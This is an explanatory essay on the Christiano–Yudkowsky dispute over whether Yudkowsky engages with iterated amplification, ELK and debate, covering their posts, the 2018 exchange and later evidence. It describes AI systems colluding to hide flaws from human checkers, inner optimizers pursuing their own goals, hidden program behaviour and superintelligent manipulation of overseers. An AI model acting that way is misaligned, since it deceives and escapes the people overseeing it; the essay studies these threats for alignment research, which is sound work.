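# Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky dismisses debate, ELK and amplification without engagement

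## What Christiano wrote about Yudkowsky's list, and the general replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano are American AI alignment researchers. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Both think advanced AI could well end human control over the future, but they disagree about how likely that is and whether current research has a real chance of preventing it.

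Whenever people describe that difference, they mention three lines of research, all of which Christiano has worked on. In iterated amplification, developers train an AI to imitate a group of weaker overseers who split a problem into parts, then build the next group from the trained AI, and repeat. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that the true answer is easier to defend. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. Amplification and debate are methods of what researchers call scalable oversight, which lets people supervise AI systems on work they cannot check unaided.

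On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives many reasons to expect catastrophe. Christiano replied on 19 June with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". Readers often summarize his complaint as being that Yudkowsky dismisses debate, ELK and amplification without engagement. This is close to what Christiano wrote but not exact, and the difference affects whether the complaint is fair.

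### The list and the answer

In a list of 43 numbered items, Yudkowsky argues that on the present course the first people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with at least the breadth of human intellectual ability) will kill everyone. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. But he argues that nobody has that textbook, that competition between developers leaves little time, and that the first attempt with a really dangerous system has to succeed because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

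Much of Yudkowsky's list depends on whether an alignment method could align a system powerful enough to perform a "pivotal act", one large action that stops anyone else from building a destructive AGI. He thinks that whoever first has an aligned AGI must use it for such an act. His stock example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He thinks most methods fail this test because either the system is too weak for the act or it is strong enough and the method no longer controls it.

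The middle of the list gives Yudkowsky's reasons for the second half of that dilemma. Developers must train a system in safe conditions and then hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Human raters make systematic errors, and a system that learns from their ratings learns the errors too. Nobody can read the numbers inside a neural network well enough to know what it is planning, and people cannot foresee all the consequences of a plan they could not have devised. Near the end, he writes that the field has no candidate plans that survive his pointing out the holes in them.

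Christiano opens with 19 substantial agreements with Yudkowsky. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup. He thinks many projects called alignment research make no progress on the key difficulties. He also agrees that no current plan has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration and modification, so his post is not a defence of finished solutions.

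Christiano then lists 27 disagreements, which he warns at the top are "mostly stated without argument". Many are about forecasting questions, such as whether capabilities will jump, how soon AI systems will speed up research, and whether AI developers could take over the world in secret. But one concerns the test just described. Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that no particular action has to be decisive, because aligned systems can lower the risk bit by bit by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the "free energy" on which an unaligned system might otherwise have grown explosively.

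What counts as engaging with a proposal depends a good deal on this disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right that every method must eventually control a system able to burn the world's GPUs, then one general argument about such systems can rule out many methods at once, and there is little need to discuss each one. But if a method only has to work on the next, somewhat stronger system, which then helps people align the one after, the general argument doesn't apply and somebody has to look at the method's details.

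### Two different charges

The sentence behind the popular summary is point 17. Christiano writes there that he does not think the list is "engaging meaningfully with the most serious hopes" for solving alignment. He adds at once that this may not be the list's purpose. It matters all the same, he says, for anyone who wants to estimate the probability of doom, to contribute to a solution, or to complain that other people have not produced similar lists. (Yudkowsky had done the last of these, taking the fact that nobody else wrote such a document as a sign of how few people could.)

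Christiano's point 17 criticizes only one document, and he qualifies the criticism generously. A list of difficulties need not discuss anyone's solutions, but Yudkowsky also wrote that no existing plan survives his scrutiny. Readers can judge that claim only by seeing how the best plans fail, and the list discusses none of Christiano's.

In point 13, which is harsher and broader, Christiano says that Yudkowsky often objects to a particular implementation of a research project and concludes that the project is hopeless. He thinks this logic is faulty because of what he calls the existential quantifier. Someone who believes in a line of research claims that *some* version of it will work, and future researchers get to choose the version, so showing that one version fails refutes very little. Christiano says a critic must at least engage with the strongest existing versions, "and if you haven't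 done that (as Eliezer hasn't)" then you need a different kind of argument. Even a critic who has done so still has to ask whether the objections are the kind people could overcome as they learn more. Christiano also sees a double standard in how readily Yudkowsky assumes that a future AI will find *some* way to cause trouble, when he is much slower to assume that future humans will find some way to prevent it.

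This is a good argument, though it proves less than it seems to. Yudkowsky had already conceded that a solution exists, which is the point of his textbook from the future. He denies that people will find it in time and get it right on the first critical try. The dispute is therefore about a search with a deadline, and a critic can reasonably say that the present candidates are far from a solution and that nobody knows how to get closer. But he can't say this with any authority unless he knows those candidates well, so Christiano's minimum requirement holds even if the rest of the quantifier argument does not.

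Point 13 also differs from point 17 in its target, since its parenthesis is about Yudkowsky and not limited to his list. Taken literally, it means that he has never met the strongest versions of the proposals he rejects. Near the end of the post, Christiano says something similar about people with Yudkowsky's views in general: they have not engaged very productively with those who disagree and have often made such engagement hard. Christiano's example in point 13 is the use of interpretability tools (methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network) in training, and his next point also uses interpretability as its illustration, so point 13 is not specifically about debate, ELK and amplification.

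Anyone can test Christiano's charge against the list by reading the list. His charge against Yudkowsky's record is much easier to refute, since a single serious discussion of a strong proposal would damage it, and Yudkowsky published a detailed critique of amplification in 2018.

### What the two posts name

The words "amplification" and "eliciting latent knowledge" do not occur in "AGI Ruin", and Yudkowsky does not mention debate as a training method, but some of his items plainly bear on these proposals. He argues that AIs set to check one another will strike bargains, that words expose only the surface of human thought and so are poor material for imitation, and that no reward computed from sensor readings reliably tracks what is happening in the world. A defender of the list could say that these items answer the proposals without naming them. Christiano partly anticipates this reply.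 In point 24 he notes that he may be misunderstanding the item about AIs bargaining, which might be a response to "random things people say on the internet" rather than to strategies that researchers are exploring. Even so, he thinks it addresses relatively weak versions of the idea.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* only partly fits the popular summary of Christiano's complaint. In points 24 and 25, Christiano defends the idea of having AI systems criticise one another before human judges, which is debate. In point 27, he cites ARC's report on ELK as a more careful treatment of difficulties like Yudkowsky's. He never mentions amplification by name, but he comes close to it in the list of agreements. There he accepts that there is probably no fixed reward function that one could safely let an arbitrarily smart AI optimise as hard as possible, and adds in parentheses that he is most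 optimistic about approaches in which the reward function gets smarter in parallel with the AI. Only readers who know his earlier work will recognise this as amplification.

In point 21, which people who quote the post tend to leave out, Christiano says that most points on his list are not part of his central hopes or plans. These include the two he has just argued: that checking a research proposal is much easier than producing one, and that AI trained to imitate human thought may be economically competitive. His own research deals with cases where almost every factor works out badly. He raises the easier cases because things could go well in many ways, only one of which has to happen, and a good share of the probability of survival may lie in worlds where the problem is milder than the one he studies.

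This makes the post an odd defence of the three proposals. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky does not address the most serious hopes, but he does not describe those hopes himself or argue at length that any of them will work. That is reasonable in a list of disagreements, and ARC had published its report about six months earlier. Still, someone who read only the two posts would learn that serious hopes exist without learning what they are. Readers who summarise the complaint using the three names are combining the post with what they already knew about Christiano.

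### "All wrong"

The best-known example of Yudkowsky apparently dismissing Christiano's work comes from the year before the list. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) is a lightly edited transcript of a chat in early September that year between Yudkowsky and a group of invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous. One guest asked how he felt about the safety community. He answered "Very grim" and went through a few names, saying that Christiano "is trying to have real foundational ideas, and they're all wrong".

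This is a very short verdict on years of work, but people who quote it as an insult usually leave out the rest of the sentence. Yudkowsky called Christiano one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas at all, and said that with ten more like him something might go right. In the same answer, he described most of the rest of the field as a desert of work that was fake, pointless or predictable.

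Yudkowsky had also responded to specific proposals earlier in the same chat. A guest suggested scalable oversight, in which people vet an AI's output with the help of other AIs whose own tasks people can already check. Yudkowsky replied that he had seen no plausible story, for any particular system design, of how thoughts that humans can oversee would combine into powerful outputs that they cannot oversee but can still trust. The guest then suggested that people might be able to check arguments or proofs that a design is safe without having to produce either the design or the argument. Yudkowsky answered that an untrustworthy superintelligence could argue people into falsehoods, or manipulate them in ways they would not understand even after being told. He said they would need grounds to trust the system before they dared to read its arguments, and asked where those grounds would come from.

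The guest replied that the plan started from work people already know how to check, not from a superintelligence, and used AI to automate that work step by step. Yudkowsky then objected that the method would be too slow, no longer that its outputs would deceive anyone. He said someone would end the world with code stolen from a less careful project while the careful one still had some fifty years of ordinary research left to do. He also worried that in amplification, when developers train a fast system to copy the results of a slow one, the copy will not be entirely faithful, because gradient descent (the standard procedure for adjusting a network's numbers during training) is imperfect.

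These are real objections, and the last concerns a specific step in a specific proposal. Yudkowsky clearly knew what he was rejecting. But he gives each objection only a sentence or a short paragraph, offers no calculation to support the forecast of fifty years, and does not ask whether an imperfect copy could still be good enough. By the standard of point 13, this is where engagement would begin.

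### How much a critic must explain

The comments under Christiano's post focus less on the three proposals than on how people should argue about such things, a subject Christiano had raised in his closing remarks. He wrote that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but asserts conclusions much stronger than the arguments support. He also doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for people who disagree with him, which would require stating their view so well that they accept the statement as their own.

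The standard is appealing because it is hard to refute the strongest version of a view without being able to state it. But nobody ran the test, so Christiano's remark is a prediction. The test also does not measure whether an objection is sound. Someone might raise a fatal objection to a bridge design without being able to explain the design as its engineer would. Failing the test would show that the critic has probably not considered how the other side would reply. That is much more damaging to a critic who claims near-certainty than to one who says only that he has noticed a problem.

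Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky, also questioned his certainty. Ngo wrote that if Yudkowsky's reasoning justified his confidence, he would have much more to say about the details of the ideas behind it, such as consequentialism (roughly, choosing actions by their expected results) and the lessons of human evolution. Yudkowsky had said many times in their debate that he found these ideas hard to explain, which Ngo took as evidence that Yudkowsky did not understand them well enough. Ngo granted that many people really had been bad at following Yudkowsky, but thought the lack of detail had since become the bigger obstacle.

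Being unable to explain something doesn't necessarily mean not understanding it well enough. Experts in many fields see that something is wrong before they can say why, and some never can. Christiano treats the matter more carefully in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He imagines two mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem. Both may have excellent intuitions, trained on years of formal proofs, but they still have to settle the question by the ordinary rules of proof. He adds that if Yudkowsky's intuitions come instead from watching the world for twenty years, they should yield better predictions than other people's, and he offers to make predictions against Yudkowsky. On this view, an expert can have a good intuition before he can explain it, but that doesn't mean other people should share his confidence before he has produced either arguments or a track record. Ngo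 similarly credited Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions at a very high level of abstraction and urged those who find them compelling to work them out in detail, for instance with toy models.

Another commenter said they had privately written a list of disagreements when "AGI Ruin" came out, and that it largely matched Christiano's. One entry was that Yudkowsky does not seriously engage with any of the most promising approaches and, "by his own admission", probably could not pass an ideological Turing test for them. The commenter gave no reference for the admission, which would be the strongest evidence in the exchange if someone could produce it.

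Yudkowsky's reply to this comment began with "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people were afraid to voice disagreement until Christiano had done it first, and said that they should speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. He was right that nobody can engage with objections that are kept private. But his reply is weaker as an answer to Christiano, whose proposals had been public for years.

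Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, agreed with almost everything in Christiano's post but listed some exceptions, one of which concerns point 15. There Christiano had accused Yudkowsky of ignoring the kind of system that developers are likely to build, which learns many small tasks with quick feedback and then combines those abilities in large collaborative projects. Shah, who said he was not confident in his reading, thought the relevant item of Yudkowsky's list meant that a system trained on weak tasks will either be too weak to build nanotechnology, or will have acquired a general core of intelligence and will kill its makers once they set it to work on nanotechnology. If Shah is right, Christiano misstated Yudkowsky's argument while complaining about his lack of engagement. The item's wording allows both readings. Yudkowsky says that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology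 would be too expensive and that good behaviour must therefore carry over from cheaper and safer tasks. He does not discuss large projects made up of small tasks, so this part of Christiano's complaint stands on either reading.

Shah also doubted Christiano's claim, in point 22, that AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. Christiano agreed that he had been wrong and retracted the claim. The point is minor, but no other objection in these comments visibly changed anyone's stated view.

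Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist with her own mathematical research programme, later reviewed Christiano's post for the annual review on the forum LessWrong. She complained that he often answers Yudkowsky without first restating Yudkowsky's position, which makes the post hard to follow in places. She traced their disagreements to three sources. The first is the speed of AI progress, which Christiano expects to be gradual and fairly predictable, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. Their views on pivotal acts follow largely from this difference. The second is their attitude to "prosaic" alignment, the attempt to align systems built with roughly today's methods. The third, which she called the metadebate, is about how much confidence Yudkowsky's arguments and record can support.

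Kosoy mostly sided with Christiano on the metadebate. She wrote that Yudkowsky makes many confident claims on vague arguments, and that his old prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson was badly biased. But she thought Christiano had failed to address Yudkowsky's relevant point that when engineers overlook something in a rocket, it is far more likely to explode than to be unusually efficient. Human flourishing is likewise a narrow target, so ignorance about AI ought to make people more worried, even if no single argument for doom is conclusive. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds uncertainty reassuring, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky's degree of confidence or show which proposals are worth pursuing. On prosaic alignment, Kosoy engaged with a proposal in the way Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to. She considered splitting a task into small steps that human overseers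 can check separately, and gave reasons to doubt that the important tasks can be split that way.

She had sorted the field, half in jest, into "Prosers", who trust experiments on existing systems, and "Poets", who want to solve the problem on paper first, and she had put Yudkowsky among the Poets. He objected that he does not expect paper solutions to work either, and that he advises humanity to back off and augment human intelligence before going any further. His pessimism therefore covers MIRI's own approach as well as Christiano's proposals. "AGI Ruin" had already listed as a failure MIRI's attempt to specify, in a consistent mathematical form, an agent that accepts being switched off.

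## Iterated amplification and the exchange of 2018

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique deals with iterated amplification, and nearly every objection in it depends on some detail of how the method works. Christiano answered the critique almost paragraph by paragraph.

### How amplification works

To train an AI on a task, developers need a way to tell good work from bad. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can reliably judge a plan for a city's transit system without waiting ten years to see how it turned out. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed building up a training signal for such tasks from easier ones.

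A person starts with a question that is too hard to answer alone, such as which of two transit designs is better. They split it into subquestions (what each design costs, whom it serves badly, what could go wrong), put each one to a copy of the current AI assistant, and combine the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the group's answer by itself. The person repeats the process with copies of this slightly better assistant. The group doesn't have to be efficient, because the next assistant still has something to learn from if ten copies and a person do 10% better than one copy.

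Suppose the person always asks ten subquestions, and each worker spends one day. The starting assistant imitates the person working alone. In the first round the person consults ten copies of it, so the group does 11 days of work, and the new assistant learns to match the result. In the second round each of the ten copies stands in for 11 workers, which makes 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 days. The third round gives 1,111 days and the fourth 11,111, or about thirty years of one person's time. The person still makes only ten calls per question, because the assistant has already learned to match the work of the layers below, so nobody has to assemble 11,111 workers. This arithmetic assumes that the copying is perfect and that thirty years of thought can be cut into one-day pieces, and Yudkowsky doubted both assumptions.

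The hope for alignment rests on an argument by induction. Developers begin with an assistant weak enough to trust. If a person working with trustworthy assistants makes a trustworthy group, and if training the next assistant on that group keeps it trustworthy, then every later assistant will be trustworthy too, however capable it becomes. In a 2017 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200 they can build one with an IQ of 199, so the overseer is never far behind the system in training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as an added safeguard, the person and the current model together inspect the model whenever training changes it.

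Christiano and two colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one, a network had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. This question can be split into smaller ones, such as where the item is after 20 shuffles and where an item in that position goes after 20 more. The networks learned all five tasks almost as fast as networks trained on the correct answers. They needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the short program that split the questions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked answers. But no person did the splitting, and the researchers said their results showed nothing about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

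### The objections and the answers

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* consists of Yudkowsky's notes from March 2018 with Christiano's replies inserted. Yudkowsky complains in general that the scheme has too many free variables. He says that when he objects to one setting, Christiano answers with another that makes a different difficulty worse, and that he can't find one consistent setting under which the whole scheme works.

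Yudkowsky begins with the induction. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols so well that people outside his room take him for a Chinese speaker. Yudkowsky grants that the room as a whole understands Chinese, but the man inside doesn't, so he cannot use the room to order the food he likes. Similarly, decent people passing notes according to rules could run a program whose purposes none of them can see, and their decency would have no effect on it. Christiano had once described to him a large group, before training compressed it, as people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other workers, with no one holding the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

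Christiano replied that he had never relied on the principle that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thinks misalignment comes specifically from some process in the system that searches for ways to reach a goal nobody intended. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds capability without creating one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could together carry out a harmful search, and that amplification fails if it requires one. This is a real answer, but as Christiano acknowledged, it depends entirely on whether hard thinking can be split up without such a search. He hoped that he and Yudkowsky could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them.

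Yudkowsky had offered a hard task. His workers start the day knowing only arithmetic, can get as far as algebra by the end of it, and then stop for good. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error. He chose it because he thought no everyday metaphor could convey it to someone without calculus. The workers could operate a machine that runs a smarter program, but he thought that would put them back in Searle's room. He wasn't even sure that a system of one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever discover fire or invent the wheel. Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle it was to run the experiment, but inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He expected amplification to manage things that seemed to him harder, but he did not know what Yudkowsky would count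 as harder. The two never agreed on a substitute task, so the objection did not lead to a test.

They also disagreed about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which Christiano used as a model for amplification. In AlphaGo, a slow search finds better moves than the network does alone, the network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network makes the next search better. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won. An amplified group has no such external check on whether its answers are improving, so it can get no further than its original workers would with unlimited time. Christiano accepted the limit but did not think it was serious, because he expects that people, even those with only a short time each, will eventually converge on good enough answers.

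Amplification's use of imitation attracted Yudkowsky because it seemed to avoid what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube (X), but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Training that rewards X does not protect against such extra behavior. But a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have only the properties that the person has, so nobody would need to look for hidden ones.

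He then argued that perfect copies are out of reach. Beating the old Go master Shuusaku is easier than imitating his play so exactly that a scholar couldn't tell the difference, and a person far cleverer than a pocket calculator still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore have to be a superintelligence already, and developers would need a way to align it. The safety of an imperfect copy depends on how it differs from the original. A copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points duller would be fairly safe, but one that merely passes for human when people question it could hide anything that people can't detect.

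Christiano totally agreed that exact imitation was implausible, but said his approach did not depend on it. He hoped to deal with X-and-only-X in two other ways. A smarter overseer would have some insight into the weaker system's thinking and could recognise when an action had a bad hidden purpose. Developers would also train the system specifically against its worst cases. If both worked, an imperfect copy might make many mistakes without being dangerous. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

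The last objection is about the amount of work required. Christiano had once suggested training a million predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one was honest, and testing them against real people wherever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated how many tests this would take if a dishonest predictor needed to corrupt only one message in a million. A million tests would barely move the odds against it, and catching it reliably would take some 14 million. Each test takes a person a day, so the total is about 38,000 years of work. He added in an edit that, after five more minutes' thought, he might have seen a way that took less work. Christiano thought clever mathematics could reduce the work to a small fixed number of tests per bad predictor, but he had already become pessimistic about the whole idea for other reasons. He was also stricter than Yudkowsky about speed.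 Yudkowsky would have tolerated a system that ran twenty times slower than its unsafe rivals, while Christiano thought that even ten times slower was almost hopeless.

### What the exchange does to the charge

In 2018 Christiano called these "all legitimate difficulties" and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, though not with his account of what Christiano currently believed. He thanked Yudkowsky for giving him the benefit of the doubt by arguing against so many alternative versions. In point 13 Christiano complains of nearly the opposite, that Yudkowsky picks one implementation and condemns the project. So the claim that Yudkowsky has never engaged with a strong version of Christiano's ideas is false for amplification.

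The complaint is false mainly for amplification as Yudkowsky understood it in early 2018. Two of his five objections, on exact imitation and on the million predictors, address ideas that Christiano did not hold or had given up. Yudkowsky barely discusses the two safeguards that Christiano did rely on, the first of which is close to the problem that ARC later named ELK. Anyone trying to show in 2022 that Yudkowsky had kept up would need newer evidence.

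Yudkowsky also wrote in the notes that he did not claim to be able to pass Christiano's ideological Turing test, and that he might be criticising a straw version of the view. This is probably the admission that a commenter recalled four years later, but it is weaker than admitting that he would fail, and he said it only about Christiano. The caveat was sensible for a scheme that kept changing. However, it fits badly with "AGI Ruin", where he confidently rejects every existing plan without any such caveat.

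Yudkowsky was much warmer about the work than the later quarrel suggests. He thought it a large and unusual accomplishment to have an idea that squarely addressed even one alignment difficulty, said that no MIRI paper could align an AGI either, and recommended "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use". Still, he summed up his objections by saying that nobody could get an aligned AGI this way without already having an aligned superintelligence.

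### Imitation in 2022

In June 2022 Christiano went back to Yudkowsky's 2018 remark that it was "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people well enough to stay smart and good, even inside a Chinese Room Bureaucracy. He thought progress in language modelling made that objection look much worse. It now seemed to him that, well before developers had anything dangerous, they would have inexact imitations of people that did useful work and broadly shared common-sense views of what one ought to do. He thought those qualities would probably survive when many copies worked together, but that this was not yet clear.

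Nate Soares of MIRI replied that it did not look much worse to him yet. He doubted that hard thinking, such as reaching a mathematical insight, could be divided among many harmless reasoners without the group becoming dangerous, and he thought there had been little evidence either way. He saw good behaviour in a weak system as little evidence about its stronger successors. Christiano complained that nothing seemed to count against this model until the end of the world, and asked which tasks it implied AI could not do. Soares eventually answered that he would be surprised if tools like Copilot, GitHub's code-writing assistant, improved smoothly until they could program projects as complex as Twitter with no human help. He also conceded that he was losing a little ground every day to Christiano, who had predicted each small step more precisely.

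"AGI Ruin" contains a different argument against imitation. In item 32, Yudkowsky says that words record only the surface of human thought, so a system that learns from words alone will probably not become powerful unless it develops inner intelligences that work out what the humans are thinking. A system that does this is no longer really imitating. In point 20 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called this argument fairly plausible but far from obvious. He replied that developers have many options between copying a person's individual steps and training purely on final results. Five years of progress had persuaded him that the chance that imitation would be economically competitive when AI transforms the world was closer to 50-50.

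In the comments, Yudkowsky granted that imitation can produce powerful systems, but said that in the limit developers just get a powerful inner optimizer, a process inside the network that has its own goals and imitates people to achieve them. Christiano did not deny this but asked when this switch happens, and in particular whether it happens before or after the system becomes superhuman. The order seemed safe to him in the language models of 2022, which could plan and solve problems because they imitated people who do, rather than imitating people to solve some problem of their own. He took each stronger model of this kind as weak evidence that the switch would come late. Another commenter expected the switch once a system could infer facts about people from its knowledge of the wider world, but could not name a milestone that anyone could check. Christiano arguably had the better of this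 exchange, but only because Yudkowsky gave no argument about timing, which his conclusion requires.

### Evidence on splitting up work

Early tests of the idea were inconclusive. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), an OpenAI project that Christiano helped manage, applied it to novels. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book, which made their feedback more than fifty times cheaper. About 5% of the summaries matched human quality, but many left out important details or missed the broader context, as one would expect if nobody in the group sees the whole book. A fixed rule divided the text, so the project did not test whether anyone can find a good way to split a harder task.

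Ought, a research nonprofit, studied that question by showing each participant only a small part of a problem, an approach it called factored cognition. In a similar exercise, *solving math problems by relay*, the groups struggled, and the organiser could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were the cause. Whatever the cause, a handful of people with no automation is a poor substitute for a tree of 11,111 workers.

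In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the whole approach was a mistake. He accepted that some work splits well, as production lines and competitive markets show, but said that a plan for alignment has to split *every* subproblem it meets, and that a single subproblem people can't split is enough to ruin it. He also worried that workers in a large tree would pass catchy arguments upwards whether or not they were true. If one worker far down replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear such an argument, others will pass it on. With enough workers, the messages that reach the top will be the catchiest of a very large number.

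Wei Dai, another longtime writer on alignment, objected that human organisations suffer largely because their members want different things, which copies of one person would not. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter pointed out that adding people to a company helps, even if each one helps less than the last. That is enough for amplification to keep making progress on tasks that can be divided at all, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's point about the one task that can't be.

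Recent work has largely dealt with one part of the problem, the build-up of small errors. If each worker in the earlier example is wrong 1% of the time and every answer matters, a group of 111 gets everything right only about a third of the time, and a group of 11,111 practically never does. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, to a separate AI agent. For each move, they kept asking new agents until one answer led by a set number of votes. By their formula, if agents err 1% of the time, a four-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a hundred million. Their system used fairly small models and made more than a million moves without a mistake.

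So imperfect copies can do very long pieces of work if their mistakes are mostly independent and the right answer is the most common one. Voting doesn't correct a bias that all the copies share. Meyerson and colleagues also divided the task into steps themselves, which leaves open how an AI might find such a division. Their system is about as pure a Chinese Room Bureaucracy as anyone has built. It works because people outside it understand the puzzle, and the agents' own values, if they had any, wouldn't affect what it does.

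Agents that split up their own work are now common. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a main agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 divides each stage of a software project into small tasks and gives each one to a fresh subagent that sees only that task. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a similar system for long everyday requests. Coding agents have gone a long way towards what Soares said would surprise him, and his doubts about how far such tools could get look much weaker than in 2022.

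But neither system is much like Christiano's one-day workers. Both keep the overall goal in one place. The main coding agent can hold a million tokens of text (several long books' worth) at once, and OneDayAgent keeps the original request as the aim every subtask has to serve. In the coding study, results also got noticeably worse when the main agent had less room to think, above all on complex programming and debugging. Much of the ability therefore comes from a strong coordinator that sees the whole project, and Yudkowsky never denied that a capable mind can delegate.

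The larger difficulty is that these agents, which began by imitating human text, got much of their programming ability from reinforcement learning on results, in which developers reward a model when its code passes the tests. Amplification is for tasks that have no such tests. Christiano and colleagues said at the outset that getting a training signal is trivial where a program can score the work. The success of coding agents therefore counts against Soares's forecast, and somewhat in favour of splitting up work, but it cannot show that imitating groups of overseers would have taken AI as far. Training on tests also brings back the X-and-only-X problem in its original form, because tests can establish that a program does what the developers asked but not that it does nothing else.

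## Debate between AI systems

Debate is one attempt to catch what such tests miss, by training a second AI to look for what the first has hidden or got wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI.

### How debate works

Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until a person judges which of them said the most useful true things. The debate is zero-sum. "AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the debate had ended earlier, the judge might have chosen Bali because it sounds warmer, without knowing about the passport problem, or Alaska without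 knowing about the expedited service. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing left to say that it thinks would change the judge's mind.

Each debater attacks a weak point in the other's case, so the debate follows a single line through what may be an enormous tree of arguments instead of covering every consideration. This can make a very long argument short. Suppose Alice reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, each simple enough for a person to check, and Bob thinks the result is wrong. Alice has to give the value after 500,000 steps. If her result is wrong, one of the halves must contain an error, and Bob says which. She then gives the value at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten rounds they are arguing about fewer than a thousand steps, and after twenty about a single step, which the judge checks.

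The paper's main theoretical result generalises this by replacing the person with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer the questions in the class P without help. If one AI may propose an answer *x*, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there an *x* that passes the check?", which make up NP. If a second AI may reply with an objection *y*, the question becomes whether there is an *x* that no *y* defeats. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns, perfect debaters lead the judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That class includes working out perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit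 on its length.

The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge never errs on the final small step. For real people, Irving and his co-authors rely on a separate claim, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this holds. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original scheme needed an honest debater who could simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps. It presents a scheme in which an honest debater with limited computing power can win, though people still have to judge the small questions well.

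Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole image, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the six-pixel debates. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. A liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules let the debaters reveal only lit pixels, so the honest debater could not show that part of the 8 was missing.

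### Whether the AIs would oppose each other

In item 34 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that people can't take part in bargains between superintelligences because people can't reason reliably about such systems' code. He concludes that twenty superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. Item 35 applies this to AIs that check one another. He imagines an AI that designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and another that checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains more by staying silent than by reporting any flaw in the design.

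In point 24 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano answers that debate doesn't depend on what the AIs want. Developers can use gradient descent to search for a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, and a system that stays silent will score badly. He then accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that AI systems will cooperate and the claim that the activities developers can check, and so train for, will not work as checks and balances. Christiano says Yudkowsky's argument fails if either claim is false.

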